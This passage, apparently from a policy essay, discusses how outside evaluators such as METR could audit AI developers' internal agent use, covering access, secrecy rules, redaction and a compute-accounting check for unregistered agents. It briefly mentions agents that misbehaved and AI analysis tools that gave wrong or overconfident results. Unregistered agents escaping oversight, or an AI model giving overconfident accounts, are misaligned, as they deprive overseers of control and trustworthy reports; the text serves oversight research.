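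Anthropic has offered METR more access. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, METR's staff will have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's offices, hardware and internal tools, and employees should share information with them. The exceptions include the design of Anthropic's models. This exception should hardly limit a study of exposure, since an evaluator can count agents and list their permissions without knowing how the model works internally.

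Developers do have reasons for caution. They worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. METR also disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. During the July visit to OpenAI, the two researchers had an escort and used company devices that stayed on the premises.

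Rules on secrecy can also discourage staff from talking. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in early October, saying that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns, and neither side has published enough for outsiders to judge. An engineer who has heard about the case may still hesitate to tell an evaluator about an unrecorded group of agents. A written rule that staff may always discuss the number, permissions and monitoring of agents would remove some of that hesitation.

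Redaction is also disputed. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The July visit produced a 61-page internal report, of which METR and Redwood Research agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive parts, and, unlike in some earlier evaluations, the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. A redacted report is still useful to readers if it comes with such a statement. Exposure figures also need less redaction than most findings, because a total of agent-hours does not reveal how to defeat a monitor.

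Lack of time limits what any evaluator can do, even with full access. Semafor reports that the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack found about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged a million tokens, three people reading full time would need about 11 years to finish them. Greenblatt later wrote that the AI agents the investigators relied on often produced analysis that was wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Ordinary software can do most of the work of adding up hours and permissions, because this requires far less judgement than working out why an agent misbehaved.

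### Compute as a cross-check

Every agent needs chips to run on, whether or not it is registered, so an accountant could look for unregistered agents by comparing the work the chips did with the work the company reports. Suppose the chips that run a company's models produced 100 billion tokens for internal use in one week, and its registered agents and staff account for 85 billion. If a typical agent produces 40,000 tokens an hour, the unexplained 15 billion would be enough for 375,000 agent-hours, or about 2,200 agents working around the clock.

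The missing tokens might have an ordinary explanation, such as an unlabeled test. But the company would know how many tokens it had to find, and an evaluator could ask about them without reading any transcripts or learning anything about the model's design.

The accountant has to measure the chips that run agents separately from the rest of the cluster. In the earlier example, a developer had 10,000 research chips and ran all its agents on 500 of them. A 1 per cent error in measuring the whole cluster would be 100 chips, enough to hide 20 per cent more agents. The same error in measuring only the 500 chips would be 5 chips, enough to hide 1 per cent more. A company that wanted to make such checks possible would therefore keep its agents on a separate group of chips and meter that group closely. The accountant would also need the company's cloud bills, because the meter would miss agents on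 rented machines.
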